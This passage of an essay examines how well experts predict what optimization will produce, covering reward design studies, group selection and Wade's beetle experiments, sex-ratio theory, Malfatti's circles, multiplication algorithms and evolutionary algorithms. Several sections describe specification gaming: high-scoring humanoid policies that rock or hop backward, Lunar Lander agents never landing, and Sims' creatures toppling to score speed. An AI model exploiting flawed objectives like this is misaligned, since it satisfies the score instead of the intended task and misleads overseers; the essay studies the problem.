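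The 2025 experiment gives stronger evidence. Participants were judging functions that somebody else had written, so they had no design of their own to defend. In the unaided condition, they could see the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and watch video clips of each, including some in which the agent was hardly ever fed, but they still chose the better function only 65% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points when they were given the coefficient, although it showed them no new behavior. It is calculated by adding up the rewards and comparing the rankings.

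This argument has two gaps. The clips came from half-trained agents that were learning the true goal, so they may not have shown any agent staying at the water. Participants could also have picked the function with the higher coefficient without understanding either function, so we don't know whether they would have reached the right answer by doing the calculation themselves.

A cleaner test would include reward functions that look bad but work. Someone who adds up rewards carelessly should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes expecting an agent to sit at the water when it would go and eat, while someone who thinks wishfully should err mainly by expecting good behavior. P25's function with the food three steps away would suit this test, since it rewards hunger but still favors foraging.

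Hungry-Thirsty is also a poor test of wishful thinking. The agent has six actions and few strange solutions are possible, so the task could hardly reveal a failure to imagine one. In a more complex environment, people might add up the rewards correctly for every plan they think of and still miss the plan with the highest total.

### When the computer does the sums

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), suggests that adding up isn't the only difficulty. It used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, such as progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, set the weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips, but they couldn't train an agent to test the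 weights.

All 11 could see the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, so they didn't have to calculate it themselves. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The team then trained agents on the final functions and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average was 63% for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Four of the five people without it wrote functions whose agents never landed, while the fifth person's agents landed 99% of the time. The groups were so small that one more success like that would have about doubled the average of the group without it.

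Two of the functions gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and had the same weights for distance and leg contact. They differed only in small weights on speed, tilt and engine use. Agents trained on one landed on the pad every time, and agents trained on the other never did. The function that failed subtracted 0.1 for each engine on each step. If both engines run for 100 steps, the penalties total 20, twice the reward for landing safely. That may explain the failure, although the same function also penalized tilting ten times as heavily.

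The coefficient didn't reveal this, since it was 0.68 for the function that failed and 0.62 for the one that succeeded. The function that failed may favor something outside the clips, like a reward model that passes its accuracy check, or it may just be hard to learn from. The results don't show which. The process was also laborious, as participants adjusted their weights 40 to 50 times on average, even with the totals in view.

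### Other help for designers

It can also help to let designers consider one environment at a time. In Hungry-Thirsty, people often found reward values that worked for one layout but not for all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let people write a separate reward function for each environment (*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, 2018). Their program treats each function as evidence about what the person wants and combines them. Compared with writing one function for all environments, this took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, averaged over a grid-world task and a robot-arm task. The participants were online workers, not experts, and they could see the path the robot was supposed to take. The method helped most when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them.

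*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a program to look for situations the designer hadn't considered. The program picks the driving scene that should reveal the most about what the designer wants, shows how the car would behave there, and asks the designer to revise the reward function. In a study with 14 robotics experts, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than picking scenes at random or picking the most crowded ones. Designers had often dealt with crowding already, so crowded scenes were a weaker test than they might seem. One scene the program picked was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the simulated car crashed.

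The more recent *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes building the reward from the outcomes people care about, without rewarding intermediate behavior. This should exclude terms like P25's reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. But a more natural format may not be enough by itself. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that users did about equally well whether they stated a goal or wrote a reward function, although they strongly preferred stating goals.

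Language models can now do much of the work of reward design. They write reward code, train a policy on it, and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests 30 ideas for improving this loop, some from earlier papers and some from the team. Only four clearly helped, and many of the team's own ideas did not. A short search then tried 24 configurations, kept what worked, and produced methods that beat the published ones the team had tested. Even specialists in reward design seem to do better by running small experiments than by trusting their intuition.

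The same team also examined high-scoring policies on a popular set of simulated humanoid tasks, which comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. To check that training wasn't the cause, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as high, so the experts who wrote the rewards had not ruled out such behaviour. Only two people, both on the team, rated the movement, but few observers would call rocking in place a crawl or a walk.

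## Predicting natural selection

The people who wrote reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty knew the agent's goal and could see every number in the objective. Natural selection has no written reward function, so biologists have to work out what it selects for before they can predict its results, and for decades many of them got this wrong.

Before 1966, some biologists expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, a mistake Yudkowsky blames on wishful thinking. Vero Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, made the most detailed case in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). In *Levels of Selection*, Sinervo (1997) explains Wynne-Edwards's reasoning that a group whose members breed without limit strips its food supply and dies out, while a group whose members hold back is less likely to go extinct. If the tendency to hold back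 is genetic, it should spread as restrained groups replace the others. This process is called group selection because it depends on which groups survive or found new groups, not on which individuals leave the most young.

### Why restraint usually loses

Within a group, selection favors foxes that don't restrain their breeding. Suppose restrained foxes raise two surviving cubs each and unrestrained foxes raise four. If one fox in a hundred is unrestrained, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained foxes starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every generation, so unrestrained foxes are the majority after seven generations. Group selection can prevent this only if groups with many unrestrained foxes die out about as quickly as unrestrained foxes spread, and groups usually last much longer than the animals in them.

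The rabbits that a restrained fox leaves uneaten also feed its unrestrained neighbors. Yudkowsky gives a standard condition for restraint to spread in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*:

C/B < F

C is what the animal loses by restraint, B is what its neighbors gain, and F is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbors. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbors gain five in total, F must be above 0.2 for selection to favor restraint. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, but the relatedness of foxes that only share a valley may be close to zero.

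He also describes a simulation in which restraint reduces an animal's fitness by 3% and groups made up entirely of altruists do twice as well as selfish ones. With 25 animals in each group, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If the groups have 50 members, or the fitness loss rises to 6%, selfish animals take over completely. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that help group selection most: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no survivors from groups that fail. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature.

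Small families are poor evidence of restraint, because they can also be the best strategy for the individual. If a bird can lay either eight small eggs with a 25% chance of survival each or four large ones with a 75% chance each, the smaller clutch produces three survivors on average, compared with two from the larger clutch.

### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade created group selection in the laboratory. He started each treatment with 48 populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, each with 16 adults. After 37 days he counted the adults in every population. In one treatment he took the largest population, divided its adults into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, and continued with the next largest until he had 48 populations again. In another he did the same starting with the smallest. In the controls every population founded one successor, so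 selection could act only among the beetles within each population.

The populations responded within three or four rounds, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds, the lines selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

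Yudkowsky's evidence for wishful thinking comes from the lines selected for small population size, where he says the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. He calls this result "massively obvious in retrospect".

In his 1976 paper, Wade reported that adults in the small lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates, on average, than the controls did. The small lines also did at least as well as the controls, on average, in every other trait he measured that should affect population size. He found out why they were small by looking at the lines one at a time. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some took longer to develop, and some produced fewer eggs. The small lines differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits, which Wade attributed to the many ways a population can become small.

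A made-up example shows how the averages could mislead. Suppose the number of adults depends on three factors multiplied together, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Population | Eggs laid | Young not eaten | Young mature by day 37 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Small line 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Small line 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Small line 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

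The small lines average 0.63 on every factor, better than the control, but each produces fewer than half as many adults.

Fertility did fall in some lines, the outcome closest to what the group selectionists had imagined. This isn't proof of restraint, since a beetle that lays fewer eggs may just be unhealthy. Slow development is perhaps the oddest of the three solutions. Wade counted adults on a fixed day, so a line could count as small because many of its young weren't adults yet. The claim about female larvae doesn't seem to come from Wade's paper.

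Cannibalism was still important. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) cites later work by Wade and David McCauley that traced the evolution of population size in these beetles to larvae eating eggs. Yudkowsky instead describes cannibalism by adults.

Wade's result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Selection for small groups produced cannibals and did not especially favor restraint. But the experiment didn't test the forecast that predators would restrain their breeding, because Wade selected populations for having few adults, whereas Wynne-Edwards expected groups to survive because they didn't exhaust their food. The evidence against the forecast was that group selection is weak in nature and that predators do overbreed and crash.

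The biologists' central mistake was to treat the survival of the group as the objective without checking whether a gene for restraint would spread. It's doubtful that they failed mainly because they didn't think of unpleasant outcomes. Even someone who loved the idea of harmony in nature could have found the problem by counting the cubs that animals with and without the gene would leave. Wishful thinking may explain why they didn't count, but the beetle experiment, done a decade later, can't show whether it does.

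### What Wade concluded

Wade drew nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment, concluding that group selection can change populations quickly and substantially. He later argued that theorists had built assumptions into their models that made group selection look weaker than it is. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* points out that his method worked in both directions even though the groups were composed at random, so it didn't depend on putting relatives together.

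One likely reason is that beetles affect each other. In the simplest models, each gene has a fixed effect, so large random groups should be similar. But if a beetle's survival depends on the habits of the beetles around it, small genetic differences between groups can lead to large differences in population size, which give group selection more variation to act on.

Wade is also a co-author of *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), which counts 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, where "support" means only that a study explicitly measured such selection. In some of the studies, selection among individuals was the stronger force. The count is good evidence against the claim that group selection never happens, but it provides little evidence about whether foxes would evolve restraint.

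Imposing group selection doesn't guarantee that the groups will respond to it either. Baer and colleagues repeatedly selected tanks of a small livebearing fish for large or small populations. After six rounds, neither set of lines had changed in the intended direction, so a prediction based on the objective alone would have been wrong. The differences between tanks were barely inherited, if at all, so choosing the fullest tanks didn't produce fuller ones.

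Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce egg production, the opposite of what intuition suggests. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, compared breeding from the best layer in each cage with breeding from every hen in the most productive cages. Production fell when he bred from the best layers, because they were often bullies that suppressed their cage-mates' laying. Breeding from the best cages raised annual production from 91 eggs per hen to 237, and mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

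The article's author is a longtime advocate of group selection, but similar reversals have turned up elsewhere. According to *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), selecting individual plants for large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaf area. A forecaster can fail to predict such reversals without being sentimental, just by assuming that an individual's score depends only on that individual, when it also depends on the neighbors.

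### Fisher's sex ratio

Biologists have done much better at predicting how many sons and daughters animals produce. A group needs few males to reproduce, since one male can often fertilize many females. A farmer who wants calves therefore keeps a few bulls and many cows. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why natural selection doesn't produce a similar ratio.

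Every animal in a sexual species has one father and one mother. If M males and F females produce N young between them, then

average young per male = N/M

average young per female = N/F

If a population of 20 males and 80 females has 160 young, the average male has eight young and the average female has two. A parent can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter, so genes for producing sons spread. The advantage disappears once males are no longer scarce. This holds even if a few males do all the mating, because the argument depends only on the average.

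If a son costs a parent c in food and effort and a daughter costs d, the return on each unit of investment is N/(M × c) for sons and N/(F × d) for daughters. These are equal when

M × c = F × d

Selection therefore favors equal total investment in the two sexes. If a son takes twice as much investment to raise as a daughter, there should be half as many sons as daughters.

The roughly equal numbers of males and females in most species are weak evidence for this result, because Fisher already knew about them and because, in animals with X and Y chromosomes, the way chromosomes are inherited produces equal numbers anyway. Carvalho and colleagues ran a stronger test in *An Experimental Demonstration of Fisher's Principle* (1998). They used fruit flies carrying a chromosome that makes fathers produce mostly daughters, so the populations started with only 16% males. The share of males rose to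 32% in 49 generations.

Fisher's argument had predicted the direction and end point of the change, but not its speed. The team estimated that the flies would need about 330 generations, or 29 years, to reach 49%. A biologist who knew the optimum but expected the flies to reach it within 49 generations would have been badly wrong.

### Hamilton's correction

Fisher assumed that sons compete for mates across the whole population. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), W. D. Hamilton considered insects whose young mate where they hatch, after which the mated daughters leave. Brothers then compete mostly with each other, so extra sons are less valuable. If n mothers lay their eggs in the same place, Hamilton's formula for the best share of sons is

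(n − 1)/(2n)

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 40% for five and 45% for ten. For a single mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize their sisters.

Suppose two mothers share a site and each lays 20 eggs. The second mother follows the formula and has five sons and 15 daughters. The first mother's score is her number of daughters plus her sons' share of all the matings:

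| First mother's sons | Her daughters | All daughters at the site | Her sons' share of matings | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 33 | 2/7 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 1/2 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 2/3 | 26.7 |

Five sons is her best reply, so two mothers who both follow the formula have no reason to change.

The last row also bears on the dispute over group selection. A mother with ten sons scores 26.7 and her neighbor scores 23.3, so she wins at her own site. But the two mothers together score 50, compared with 60 at a site where both have five sons. Selection within a site therefore favors sons, while selection between sites favors daughters, and the two balance at Hamilton's 25%. In 1966 George Williams, the leading critic of group selection, suggested that an excess of females would be a sign of it, but he found no convincing cases. In 1967 Hamilton listed many. The older biologists'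 intuition about benefits to the group was therefore partly right for these insects, though they could not have derived the 25% figure from it.

Tests have supported the prediction. Allen Herre studied fig wasps, whose young mate inside the fig, and reported in *Sex Ratio Adjustment in Fig Wasps* (1985) that the share of sons rises with the number of mothers in the fig. The formula for wasps differs slightly because their sons develop from unfertilized eggs, which changes how closely family members are related. It predicts about 21% sons when two mothers share a fig. Herre later found that wasps came closest to the predicted ratios in the situations their species met most often. Selection had adapted their behavior less well to rare situations.

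In *Experimental Evolution of Reduced Sex Ratio Adjustment Under Local Mate Competition* (2011), Macke and colleagues tested the theory by letting lines of spider mites evolve for up to 54 generations under three levels of competition between brothers. The final sex ratio at each level matched the prediction.

### What a forager should eat

Optimal foraging theory applies the same approach to feeding. It usually assumes that animals try to gain energy as fast as possible, using energy gain as a proxy for reproductive success. The simplest question is whether a predator that finds poor food should eat it or keep looking for something better.

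Suppose a bird gets 10 units of energy from a large worm and 3 from a small one, and takes five seconds to eat either. Eating a small worm provides 3/5, or 0.6 units per second. If the bird finds a large worm after every ten seconds of searching, eating only large ones provides 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67 units per second, so it should ignore the small ones. If large worms take 20 seconds to find, eating only large ones provides 10/(20 + 5), or 0.4 units per second, so it should eat both kinds.

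The number of small worms doesn't appear in this calculation, so the theory predicts that a bird will start eating them only when large ones are scarce. Many people would guess that being surrounded by small worms is enough. Krebs and colleagues tested the prediction by using a conveyor belt to move pieces of mealworm past great tits (*Optimal Prey Selection in the Great Tit*, 1977). When large pieces were common, the birds mostly ignored small ones, even when the small ones were very common too. However, the theory also predicts a sudden switch between always eating small pieces and never eating them, and the birds changed gradually.

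Sih and Christensen reviewed 134 studies of optimal diet theory in *Optimal Diet Theory: When Does It Work, and When and Why Does It Fail?* (2001). The theory generally worked well for animals whose food doesn't move away, such as seeds, nectar and clams, but often failed for predators of moving prey. A likely reason is that a predator's diet depends heavily on which prey it meets and which escape, while the basic model is about which prey it chooses.

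Fisher, Hamilton and the foraging theorists all wrote down what they were counting (grandchildren, matings or energy per second), considered very few options, and calculated the result. A sex ratio is one number between 0 and 1, and a bird either eats a worm or leaves it, so there was little room for a solution that nobody had thought of. Wynne-Edwards didn't calculate whether restraint would spread, and the set of ways to keep a population small is open-ended, as Wade's beetle experiments showed. Theorists choose problems they can solve, so we can't infer from these successes how often biologists' forecasts are correct in general.

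### Stories fitted afterwards

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for dividing an animal into separate traits, inventing a purpose for each, and accepting the explanation if it sounds plausible. If the explanation fails, the biologists invent another or say that the trait is a compromise between competing demands. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists rarely consider that a trait might be a by-product of something else, or an accident.

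One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive the first time. Barash's explanation was that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the birds had instead learned that the stuffed male was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

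John Maynard Smith had already answered much of the general complaint in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He wrote that these models assume that selection has favored high scores, and that they test a particular guess about the objective, the available options and the constraints rather than whether animals are optimal. When the great tits switched gradually, for example, biologists learned that the model had left something out, perhaps the birds' mistakes in judging size or their need to keep sampling.

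This reply is only partly satisfying. Gould and Lewontin's objection was that someone who is free to add a new constraint after every failure can fit almost any result. The reply works much better for forecasts that leave nothing to adjust. Once a biologist has counted the mothers in a fig, Hamilton's theory predicts a specific share of sons, and counting the offspring can prove it wrong. The explanation for foraging theory's failure with moving prey doesn't yet have that kind of support. Sih and Christensen found the pattern in existing studies, so a fair test would have to add escape and encounter rates to the model and then predict predator diets that nobody has measured yet.

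## Expert beliefs about the best possible in mathematics

When a forecast about natural selection fails, a biologist can say that the model left out a constraint. Mathematicians who ask how to arrange circles for the largest total area can't say this, because the question fixes both the objective and the options. They also have no moral stake in the answer. If experts still guess wrong, the difficulty of the search can mislead people even without wishful thinking.

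### Three circles in a triangle

In 1803 the Italian mathematician Gian Francesco Malfatti asked how to cut three cylindrical columns from a triangular block of marble with the least waste. The columns are as tall as the block, so the task is to fit three non-overlapping circles with the greatest total area into a triangle. Malfatti's answer was three circles that each touch the other two circles and two sides of the triangle. According to *The problem of Malfatti two centuries of debate* (Andreatta, 2015), he gave no justification for this and spent the rest of the paper on how to construct the circles.

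A cruder method, called the greedy arrangement, covers more of the triangle than Malfatti's circles do. It starts with the largest circle that fits, then twice adds the largest circle that fits in the remaining space. Škorpilová (2023), in *Malfatti's problem for an equilateral triangle*, works out both arrangements for a triangle whose sides all have length 1. Malfatti's circles each have radius (√3 − 1)/4, or about 0.183, and cover 72.9% of the triangle. The greedy circles have radii of about 0.289, 0.096 and 0.096, and cover 73.9%.

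Nobody could see a difference of one percentage point in a drawing. Trying small adjustments wouldn't have revealed it either. Suppose someone enlarges one of Malfatti's circles in its corner and shrinks the other two just enough to make room:

| Radius of the growing circle | Radius of each of the others | Share of the triangle covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.183 (Malfatti) | 0.183 | 72.9% |
| 0.200 | 0.167 | 69.3% |
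| 0.230 | 0.140 | 66.9% |
| 0.250 | 0.124 | 67.7% |
| 0.289 (greedy) | 0.096 | 73.9% |

The total area falls by six points before it recovers. In this triangle, Malfatti's arrangement is a local optimum, so every small change makes it worse. A cautious person who tested it with small changes would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

In a tall, thin triangle the mistake is much easier to spot. Škorpilová gives an example where Malfatti's circles cover 35.7% of the triangle and the greedy ones 54.5%. If the triangle is extremely thin, its long sides are almost parallel near the base. The greedy arrangement stacks three circles there, each nearly as wide as the gap between the sides. Malfatti's has one circle of that width and, below it, two half-width circles side by side. A half-width circle has a quarter of the area, so Malfatti's total is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 full-sized circles,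 compared with 3 for the greedy arrangement.

It took until 1930 for Lob and Richmond to point out that the greedy arrangement beats Malfatti's in the equilateral triangle. In 1967 Michael Goldberg used numerical calculations to argue that Malfatti's arrangement is never the best in any triangle. Zalgaller and Los' proved in *The solution of Malfatti's problem* (1994) that the greedy arrangement is always best. The problem took 191 years to solve, although it is tiny compared with training a neural network. It has nine variables (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) and twelve constraints (ThatsMaths, *Malfatti’s Circles*, 2017).

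The belief probably lasted so long because few people tested it. Famous geometers such as Jakob Steiner and Arthur Cayley worked on how to construct Malfatti's circles, which is a different problem. In *The Triangle* (2019), Richard Guy lists as a paradox that Malfatti misconstrued his own problem, and calls this lucky because the problem he did solve is more interesting.

### Two guesses that were right

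Among all shapes with the same perimeter, the circle encloses the most area. Twelve meters of fence enclose 9 square meters as a square and about 11.5 as a circle. Greek mathematicians knew this more than 2,000 years ago, but nobody proved it completely until the nineteenth century. Jakob Steiner came close by showing how to improve any shape that isn't a circle, but his argument assumed that a best shape exists. Without that assumption, the same reasoning would show that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since squaring any other makes it larger. Karl Weierstrass later completed the proof.

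Zalgaller and Los' argued in a similar way. They ruled out every arrangement, other than the greedy one, in which no single circle has room to grow. Unlike Steiner, they didn't have to assume that a best arrangement exists, because a continuous score that depends on nine numbers, each confined to a closed and limited range, always has a maximum.

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computers, and in 2014 he and his collaborators finished a version that a computer had checked line by line.

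Kepler's correct guess went unproved for 387 years and Malfatti's wrong one went uncorrected for 127, so no one could have told which was right from how long each belief had lasted alone.

### How n log n became the limit

The same issue arises with algorithms, where the options are all the possible methods for a task and the best method takes the fewest steps. The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps.

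In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could do fundamentally better. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, refuted this within about a week. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method needs four small products. Karatsuba's needs three:

2 × 4 = 8

3 × 1 = 3

(2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25

The middle part of the answer is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, and the product is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Applying the trick repeatedly to long numbers reduces n² to about n^1.585.

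Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which takes n samples of a signal and calculates the strength of each of n frequencies. Done directly, this also takes about n² steps, because every frequency depends on every sample. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It splits each half the same way until only single samples are left. A list of n samples can be halved about log n times (base 2), so the total is about n log n steps, or 20 million instead of a trillion for a million samples. The FFT speeds up multiplication because, once the digits of both numbers are transformed, one product per frequency replaces the products of every digit in one number with every digit in the other.

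In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven presented such a method in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Journalists reported it under headlines like *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019), but nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* described that proof as the part of the problem still unsolved.

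The experts had some reasons for their belief. Fifty years of improvements had been getting smaller and had closed in on n log n. The FFT had stood at the same figure since the 1960s, and for the Fourier transform there were even partial proofs. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern considered circuits in which each step, or gate, forms a weighted sum of two values already calculated. He assumed that no weight is larger than 1. The proof measures how much a calculation stretches volumes. Under his assumption a gate can at most double the largest stretch so far, while the Fourier transform of n samples stretches volumes by n^(n/2). The number of gates must therefore be at least

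log₂(n^(n/2)) = (n/2) × log₂ n

Morgenstern's proof gives a minimum of 12 gates for eight samples. But the argument fails if gates can have very large weights, because one gate with a weight of a million can increase the stretch about a million times. The proof therefore covers only a restricted set of methods, and a faster method could still exist outside that set.

### The results of October and November 2026

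On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems, including methods for the Fourier transform and integer multiplication that take fewer than n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that his own n log n method had been "widely believed to be optimal". He adds that experts had expected most of the release's other startling results to be true, but had expected the multiplication result to be false.

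The multiplication method takes about n × (log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Ignoring other overhead, this ε would halve the work only if log n had about 2 × 10⁵⁴ digits, and n would be far larger still. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the Fourier improvement real only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Harvey thinks people who mock the size of ε have missed the point. Earlier records had improved on each other by factors smaller than log log n, and any fixed positive power of log n, however small, eventually exceeds log log n.

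In November OpenAI proved a limit on how fast the Fourier transform can be computed, and the proof is computer-checked. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that in the standard circuit model, with weights of any size, the transform needs about n × √(log n) gates, and that this many is enough apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, √(log n) is about 4.5, compared with 20 for the FFT's log n, so even a perfect implementation would save a factor of four or five before other overhead, and engineers will go on using the FFT. The theorem doesn't settle the limit for multiplying integers.

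The old belief was wrong about the maximum, but an engineer who relied on it would have lost nothing, because it correctly predicted what anyone would run on a phone. Small experiments couldn't have corrected it, since the October methods are better only at sizes no computer will ever handle. By contrast, a few minutes of arithmetic would have exposed Malfatti's mistake, just as adding up the rewards would have exposed the mistakes of some designers in Hungry-Thirsty.

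Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers). The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later work reduced it to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because writing the answer takes n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method has a lower one. Ignoring constants, that means about 5.6 million steps for n = 1,000, rather than 1 million with an exponent of 2.

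In both cases, experts made a natural extrapolation from recent progress. They concluded that they had reached the limit where progress had nearly stopped, and expected the exponent to fall all the way to 2 where it had continued. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had doubted the exponent of 2 because he had never seen a strong argument for it, though he had no case for a higher number.

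### What symmetry and failed attempts are worth

Malfatti's arrangement looks right partly because it treats the three corners alike. If a score doesn't change when two circles swap sizes, and it varies smoothly, its slope is zero where they are equal, but that point can be a maximum or a minimum. For two circles, a proof in Andreatta's slides shows that it is a minimum. If each circle sits in its own corner and they touch, the total area is a convex function of either radius, meaning that its graph curves upward, so the greatest value lies at an end of the range. In the equilateral triangle, two equal circles cover 48.6% of the area, the *least* of any such pair, while the greedy pair covers 67.2%.

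Area grows with the square of the radius, which favors one big circle over several medium ones. An even split is a good guess when each extra unit is worth less than the last, but not when it's worth more. Which case applies is easy to check before trusting a symmetrical answer, although Malfatti's three circles in the equilateral triangle show that a purely local check isn't enough.

Sidorenko's conjecture, another symmetrical guess, failed in October. The conjecture is roughly that, among networks with a fixed share of all possible links, those with the links spread evenly at random contain the fewest copies of any pattern whose points fall into two groups with links only between the groups. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's site, includes counterexamples.

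How much should failed attempts count? Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that a faster method does or doesn't exist, and that decades of work would have found an existing one with probability q. After those decades pass without success, the chance that one exists is

(1 − q)/(2 − q)

If q is 0.9, this probability is about 9%, so the failure is strong evidence of a limit. If q is 0.1, it is 47%, and the expert has learned almost nothing. People who have never seen the better method can hardly estimate q. For multiplication it was probably low, so decades of failure reflected what humans could find more than what was possible. Harvey, who knows the old algorithm as well as anyone alive, worked very hard for two weeks and understood only a small fraction of the main paper on the new one. Yet according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release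 took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

None of this gives a rate at which experts are wrong. Malfatti's problem is famous because he was wrong and Kepler's because the proof was so hard, but guesses that were quickly confirmed or refuted are mostly forgotten. The October release is a broader sample. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, or 21%. This percentage isn't an error rate, because a proof can also overturn what people believed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions a question about quantum circuits whose answer was yes when most researchers expected no. He also lists results that went as expected, including one about whether randomness helps computers with very little memory, where the answer "was never in serious doubt". The model had attempted about 4,000 problems,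 and expert intuition may be especially good or especially bad on the ones it couldn't solve.

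## Surprises in evolutionary algorithms

Malfatti's mistake about circles survived for more than a century. Engineers who misjudge an evolutionary algorithm usually find out much sooner, because they write the objective, let a computer search, and then look at the design that scored highest. The search repeats four steps:

1. Vary. The computer copies its current designs with small random changes, or mixes parts of two designs.
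2. Score. It tests every copy and scores it on the objective, which researchers in this field call the fitness function.
3. Select. It keeps the highest scorers and deletes the rest.
4. Repeat. It goes back to the first step, often for hundreds of generations.

Suppose the computer keeps the best 20 of 100 designs and makes five altered copies of each. If one design has a trick that always puts it and its copies in the top 20, five designs will have the trick in the next generation, 25 in the second and all 100 in the third. The method works on anything a computer can score, including bodies, circuits and programs. It is still in use. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, as an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the altered copies.

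For decades, researchers working on evolutionary algorithms told each other stories about designs that scored well in ways they hadn't expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; final version in *Artificial Life*, 2020) collected 32 of these anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. Contributors became co-authors, so the people who ran the experiments vouched for the accounts. The anecdotes are good evidence of what evolved but weaker evidence of what anyone had expected, because people may misremember their expectations, in some cases after more than 20 years.

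Whether an hour of deliberately looking for loopholes would have found these results in advance is a matter of judgement, and hindsight makes it too easy to say yes. Lehman and colleagues warn their readers about this bias.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

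A uniform tower that topples without sliding moves its center of mass sideways by half its height. Over ten seconds, a 10-meter tower averages 0.5 meters per second, and a 20-meter tower averages 1. Every change that makes the body taller raises the score immediately, while a leg is useless until something moves it in a coordinated way. Sims had not ruled out speed gained from the creature's starting height. He fixed this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

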